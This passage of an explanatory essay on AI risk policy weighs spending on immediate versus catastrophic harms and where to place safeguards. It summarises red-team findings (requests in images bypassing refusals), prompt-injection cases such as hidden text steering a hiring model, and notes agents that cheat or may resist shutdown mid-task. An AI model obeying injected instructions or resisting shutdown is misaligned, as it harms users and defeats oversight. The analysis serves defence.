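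In one study, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. People were still much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction theory, in which reading about extinction makes someone care less about a biased hiring system. It gives weaker support to the title claim of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post that quotes the results. If two worries were complements, raising one would also raise the other, but the abstract reports only that concern about immediate harms did not fall.

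The experiments cannot show how existential warnings affect budgets. People can become more worried about one thing without worrying less about another, but a committee that spends a morning on extinction cannot spend that morning on anything else. An official who remembers only three points from a briefing may remember extinction and forget a warning about mortgage decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

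Researchers could better test the effect on budgets by having participants divide a fixed sum among several risks after reading the headlines. They could also compare grants and hours of legislative debate before and after a prominent warning, although other events in the same months would complicate the comparison.

Some evidence suggests that existential risk does not always dominate the agenda. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* observes that policymakers moved away from the subject at the 2025 Paris AI summit, after safety had been a focus of such meetings for two years. By September 2026, attention in Washington had returned to the most advanced AI.

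Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. Coxon's resignation still received heavy coverage, but a story can attract many readers without persuading them to do anything. A message about familiar harms may be a better way to raise money for pandemic defences or incident reporting, even if the main purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

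In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price responds to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. He asks why we should not care about both, as well as the connections between them. His answer is right as far as concern goes, and the Zurich experiments support it, but it does not help a finance ministry that can fund only one of two programmes.

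### Sorting by urgency and consequence

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, proposes a way to share out limited resources without first ranking the two kinds of risk. Its scheme sorts situations on two dimensions. *Urgency* rises with the amount of harm already occurring and the speed at which it spreads, and with how little time remains to intervene. *Potential consequences* depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The examples in the last column are additions to the scheme:

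| Urgency | Potential consequences | Main response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Rapid action to contain the harm, with warnings and help for victims | Fraud with cloned voices |
| Lower | Widespread, building up gradually | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment | Fewer jobs for young workers |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Tests before release, and ways to intervene afterwards | A model that helps people make dangerous viruses |
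| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Routine checks and periodic review | A chatbot that misquotes fares |

The scheme sorts situations rather than whole categories, so the same kind of AI use can need different responses in different settings. Wrong answers from an airline's customer service chatbot need routine checks, but the same fault in software that controls a power grid could belong in the third row.

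The second row is useful because lawsuits and pre-release tests are not well suited to gradual harm. The World Internet Conference cites a Bank of Korea study that found 285,000 fewer people aged 15 to 29 in work in June 2026 than four years earlier. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that drop. The study could not separate AI's effect from other causes, so a ban would be premature, but the figures justify watching the trend and paying for training.

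It also cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. They did better on practice work with an AI tutor that could give them answers, but after losing access they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI. A school that monitors results could switch to a tutor that gives hints.

The scheme has no numerical thresholds, so two officials could place the same risk in different rows. Catastrophic risks are particularly hard to place. The World Internet Conference itself says that real-world exposure to them is limited and that the evidence comes mainly from tests and expert opinion. They count as urgent only if the time left to intervene is short, and Narayanan and the *AI 2027* forecasters disagree about how much time is left. The scheme also excludes military uses, so it would not cover the reported near miss with a Chinese ship.

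The scheme's largest omission is probability. A catastrophe with a 1 in 10 chance and one with a 1 in 10 million chance could sit in the same row and get the same response. The scheme also leaves out how much each response costs and how well it works. A government could use it to choose the kind of response each situation needs, and then use marginal value to decide how much to spend on each. If another $10 million for fraud warnings would avert $30 million of losses and the same sum for testing models would avert $50 million, the next $10 million should go to testing, even though fraud is already hurting people. The answer may change the following year, because the easiest tests will already be in place and criminals may have found new uses for cloned voices.

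## Choosing where in the system to put safeguards

After deciding how much to spend on a risk, a government or company still has to decide where in the system to spend the money. The cheapest place to reduce a risk is often away from its cause. A model may be able to explain how to alter a virus, but a firm that sells synthetic DNA can stop an attacker by refusing the order. Conversely, misquoted fares are deployment failures, but the model's developer may prevent more of them per dollar than the airlines can.

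Suppose 10,000 companies run chatbots on one model, and wrong prices cost their customers $300 million a year. If each company spent $20,000 a year checking answers, the checks would cost $200 million and might prevent 90% of the harm, or $270 million. If the developer spent $5 million training the model to quote prices only from a supplied document, that might prevent 30%, or $90 million. The training would prevent $18 of harm per dollar, and the checks $1.35. After the training, the checks would prevent only $189 million of harm, which is less than they cost, so only the companies with the most expensive errors should still pay for them.

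There are five main places for a safeguard:

| Place | Example of a safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model to refuse dangerous requests | Users can disguise a request or split it into harmless-looking parts |
| Access to the model | Check who customers are and suspend suspicious accounts | Does nothing once anyone can download or steal the model |
| Application | Limit the tools and data the model can use | Makes the product less useful, and every company has to get it right |
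| Using organisation | Have staff approve important decisions | Busy staff tend to approve whatever the software suggests |
| Wider society | Filter emails, check DNA orders, stockpile vaccines | The public pays, and the defence may come too late |

### Whether safety is a property of the model

The best-known case for putting safeguards outside the model is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They argue that a model usually lacks the context to judge whether a request is harmful. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email itself may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which the model has no access to. To be sure of stopping such emails, a developer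 would have to make the model refuse to write any emails, including ordinary marketing. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work better because they can be used to check the link.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, since most of an attacker's questions would be about biology in general. Even a model that only wrote true statements could help with disinformation. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

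The argument is narrower than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user does with them. They also say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and biased output. They first listed sexual images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew that exception because a model cannot know whether the person shown consented. But they still think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because this burdens legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would.

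That last concession matters more than they allow. A developer can reasonably block a whole class of requests without being able to tell good ones from bad, provided that

*s* × *h* > (1 − *s*) × *b*

where *s* is the share of requests that are malicious, *h* the harm that refusing one of them prevents, and *b* the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate one. Assume that 1 email request in 10,000 is for phishing, that each phishing email does $500 of harm, and that a legitimate email is worth $1. Refusing then prevents 5 cents of harm per request and loses about $1. For requests to make a virus more transmissible, assume that 1 in 1 million comes from an attacker, that helping the attacker adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion pandemic, and that a legitimate answer is worth $1,000. Refusing then prevents $10,000 of expected harm per request, ten times what it costs. The model has no more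 context in the second case than in the first.

The result depends on what attackers could do without the model. If 95% of them could get equally good help elsewhere, refusing would prevent only $500 in harm per request and would not be worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have good reason to insist on comparing a model with what is already available. In 2024 they thought information was the easy part of making a weapon. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which suggests that models now offer more than information anyone can look up.

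Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor do not call work on models useless, and they differ from O'Keefe over how common the exceptions are. O'Keefe's position is easier to defend, but it includes no rule that developers could use to tell the cases apart.

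The value of safeguards in the model depends partly on how much harm follows when the defences outside it fail. A phishing email that gets past a filter may cost one person some money, and the filter's maker can learn from it. A pathogen that gets past every check can spread before anyone notices. Covid-19 vaccines arrived exceptionally fast, but regulators authorised the first widely used ones about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Earlier checks, such as those on DNA orders, can stop an attacker, but someone who already works in a well-equipped laboratory may avoid them. If those checks stop 90% of attempts and refusals by the model would stop half of the rest, the refusals cut the share that get through from 10% to 5%. Halving the risk of a pandemic is worth a great deal, even though the outside checks stop far more attempts than the refusals do.

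The argument from missing context is also weak when the risk is misalignment. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, no malicious user was hiding a purpose from the agents. A developer can try to train away a tendency to cheat or to join unauthorised attacks, and contain whatever remains of it.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety engineers at the University of York, describe the same division in different terms in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. *Upstream* safety is work to find out what a general model can do in any setting, mostly through tests and simulated attacks. *Downstream* safety is the older discipline that engineers apply to aircraft and medical equipment. They start from a particular use, identify the hazards, and trace the faults that could cause them.

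The same humanoid robot needs different safeguards in different places, so engineers can't choose them by testing its model alone. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unexpectedly, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

Downstream engineers also look for *common mode failures*, in which several parts fail in the same way at the same time. Such failures are a serious problem for proposals to have one AI system guard another. McDermid and colleagues point out that two apparently different models may share weaknesses if their developers trained them on the same data. A company that uses a second model to check the first may therefore get much less protection than it expects. A fixed spending limit or a physical switch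 does not share those weaknesses.

The two traditions also have very different standards. Downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations, while attempts to get round a model's refusals have had success rates in the tens of percent in some tests. McDermid and colleagues add that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the use. Getting a model to swear in a word game does no harm, but the same failure rate would be intolerable in a system that sets drug doses. They suggest that developers pass on what they learn about a model's failures, so that downstream engineers can work out how each weakness would affect their own product. For instance, a model trained on French roads may misread German signs, and the carmaker would have to find out whether that could cause a crash.

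Some computer security professionals took this further in 2026 and criticised the habit of leaving safety to the laboratories that build the models. A hospital or bank that uses a model sees failures that the model's developer never will. Other industries do not leave safety to the builder alone. Airlines have their own safety staff although they do not build aircraft, and in 2011 US regulators told banks to check the financial models they use, even those built by outside suppliers.

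The comparison is persuasive for deployment failures, because the organisation using the system is the one that can fix them. It is less persuasive for misuse, because a terrorist using a model, unlike an airline flying an aircraft, has no reason to prevent harm. Only the developer has the access needed for some safety work, such as studying a model's internal workings, protecting it from theft, and spotting an attack spread over many customers.

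### What Microsoft's testers found

A *red team* attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses before someone else does. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's red team learned from more than 80 operations up to October 2024. Academic researchers have put much effort into attacks that use a model's internal mathematics to find an input that defeats it. The red team found that simple methods, such as rewording a request by hand, often worked as well or better. The mathematical attacks need a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give.

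The most effective attacks combined several weaknesses across the system. One product that processed video used an outdated piece of ordinary software that could have let an attacker reach internal systems through a specially made file. The product's developers updated the software and isolated it from the network. Safer training would not have helped, because the flaw was not in the model.

But the red team also found weaknesses in models. One model that reads images usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the same request appeared in a picture. Microsoft's larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest can also make a model easier to manipulate.

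"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" concludes that securing AI systems will never be finished, and that the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. That works well against fraud, because a criminal who would have to spend $1,000 to steal $200 will look for another victim. It works less well against someone who wants to cause mass death and does not care about profit. The paper draws on one company's experience and does not report how often each kind of weakness occurred, so it is good evidence that testers should examine whole systems, but it can't be used to estimate what share of the risk lies outside the model.

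### Prompt injection

In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and an applicant adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, which the model may then do.

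Older software had a similar problem, in which databases treated text from a web form as a command. Programmers largely solved it by keeping commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritize some instructions, but David C thinks the weakness may never go away completely.

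Prompt injection involves several layers of the system. The model treats data as instructions, the application determines what a compromised model can do, and the organisation decides whether anyone checks. An injected instruction might only spoil a summary, or it might empty a bank account if the model can make payments. David C recommends that a model reading an outsider's material should have no more privileges than that outsider. An assistant reading a stranger's email should therefore be unable to send the owner's files to anyone.

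Models became much harder to deceive in 2026. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from one benchmark in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat, but more often when attacks came through tools or outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

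The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200 attempts. Safeguards around the model lowered the 200-attempt success rate only to 57.1%.

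Some safeguards block far more attacks than others. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5 as a browser assistant, an older set of safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. In a different browser test, of Opus 4.8, the rate was 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. A buyer therefore can't judge how well a product resists attacks just from being told that it has safeguards.

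The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. By the rule used earlier for clean records, 129 independent trials without a successful attack are consistent with an attack success rate of up to 2.3%. Real attackers will also try methods the test did not include. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these attacks, makes the same point about a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts against another model failed. He still advises against using a model where an injected instruction could do irreversible damage. Schneier considers prevention impossible in general, although developers are getting better at blocking particular kinds of attack.

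Limits on permissions remain useful as models improve. Suppose criminals send one malicious email to each of 1 million people whose assistants read their email, and the benchmark's rates apply. Sol would obey 31,000 of the emails and Opus 5 would obey 2,000. If the assistant can make payments and each successful attack costs $5,000, the losses are $155 million with Sol and $10 million with Opus 5. If the assistant can only draft replies and each successful attack costs $10, the losses fall to $310,000 and $20,000. Using the better model cuts losses by a factor of about 15, and tightening permissions cuts them by a factor of 500.

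### Who the experts hold responsible

The experts in the Delphi survey also rated how responsible different groups are for dealing with each risk. Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies got similar ratings for most of them. Users and the affected public had the highest ratings for vulnerability, again 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but the public's responsibility was usually rated only 2 or 3. One expert's reason was that affected people lack the power to reduce the risk.

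Saeri and colleagues argue that for dangerous capabilities, weapons and misalignment, action by users or by companies further down the chain would come too late or be too limited. This is their interpretation, since the survey had no question about which safeguards work. It also used a single rating to cover who ought to act, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm. An expert could therefore rate a developer 5 because it profits from the model, while believing that a hospital is better placed to catch the model's mistakes.

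The ratings are better evidence about who should pay for a safeguard than about where it should go. A government could, for example, charge developers for checks that other companies carry out on DNA orders. Sharing responsibility is also risky, because each party may assume another is checking for problems such as the open connection in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations.

### Safeguards that reduce both risks

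Four safeguards help against many deployment failures and also against some paths to catastrophe:

| Safeguard | Use against deployment failures | Use against model-level catastrophe | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | A support bot that cannot change account settings cannot hand over an account | An agent without network access has fewer ways to attack other systems | Agents may find another route, and companies want them to do more |
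| Monitoring | Staff notice a run of wrong refunds | Staff notice suspicious requests or unauthorised messages between agents | Useless if nobody acts on the alert |
| Incident reporting | Other companies can fix the same fault | Near misses reveal which defences almost failed | Companies may hide embarrassing events |
| Tested shutdown | Staff can stop a faulty system and take over its work | Staff can stop an agent before it does more damage | Cannot recall information or copies that have already left |

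Monitoring accounts as well as individual requests provides some of the missing context. Hundreds of questions from one account may reveal a plan that wouldn't be apparent from a single question about growing cells. AI as Normal Technology makes this argument and proposes requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This method fails when attackers run a downloaded model on their own computers.

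A shutdown plan needs rehearsal because the organisation has to cope without the software as well as switch it off. An airline that has dismissed its call centre staff may be unable to turn off a faulty chatbot without stranding passengers, so managers will be tempted to keep it running. For agents, the rehearsal should cover every copy and every password they hold. A developer should also run it while the agents are busy with a task, since a model may behave differently when a shutdown would stop it from finishing.

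Of the four, only monitoring does much about a model that gives an attacker good advice. That risk also needs safeguards such as tests for dangerous biological knowledge, refusals, protection against theft of the model, and checks on DNA orders, which do little for ordinary failures. Having a clerk confirm bereavement fares, auditing a hiring system for discrimination, and offering a quick appeal against a benefits decision help only with ordinary failures.

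Organisations can undervalue shared safeguards if separate teams handle the two risks. For example, a monitoring system might cost $10 million a year, prevent $6 million of ordinary losses, and lower expected catastrophic losses by $7 million. Each team would reject the system if it counted only the losses it handles, even though the combined benefits exceed the cost by $3 million.

### A selection procedure

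Anyone choosing a safeguard can start by writing out the path from cause to harm and marking each point where someone could interrupt it. They can then estimate how much harm a safeguard at each point would prevent and what its drawbacks would be, including expense and blocked legitimate use. The remaining steps depend on who is choosing.

A developer of general-purpose models should:

1. Put safeguards in the model, or in access to it, when a failure would be irreversible and later defences are weak.
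2. Fix common errors in the model when one change would replace work by thousands of customers.
3. Give customers failure rates for each setting, with and without safeguards.
4. Pay outsiders to attack the whole system, because its own staff have less reason to find a danger that they cannot fix.

A company that uses AI should:

1. List the worst thing the system could do with each permission, and remove every permission the task does not need.
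2. Assume that any outside text could take control of the model, and require a person or a fixed rule to approve irreversible actions.
3. Compare errors with those of the staff or software it replaced, and rehearse switching the system off.
4. Choose another tool if the remaining risk is still too high.

A regulator should:

1. Place the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and use liability or fees to make those who profit share the cost.
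2. Require at least two safeguards against irreversible harm, in different places and without a shared model or supplier.
3. Collect incident reports from developers and from the organisations that use their models, since each sees failures that the other misses.
4. Move the duty if those reports show that the party holding it cannot prevent the harm.
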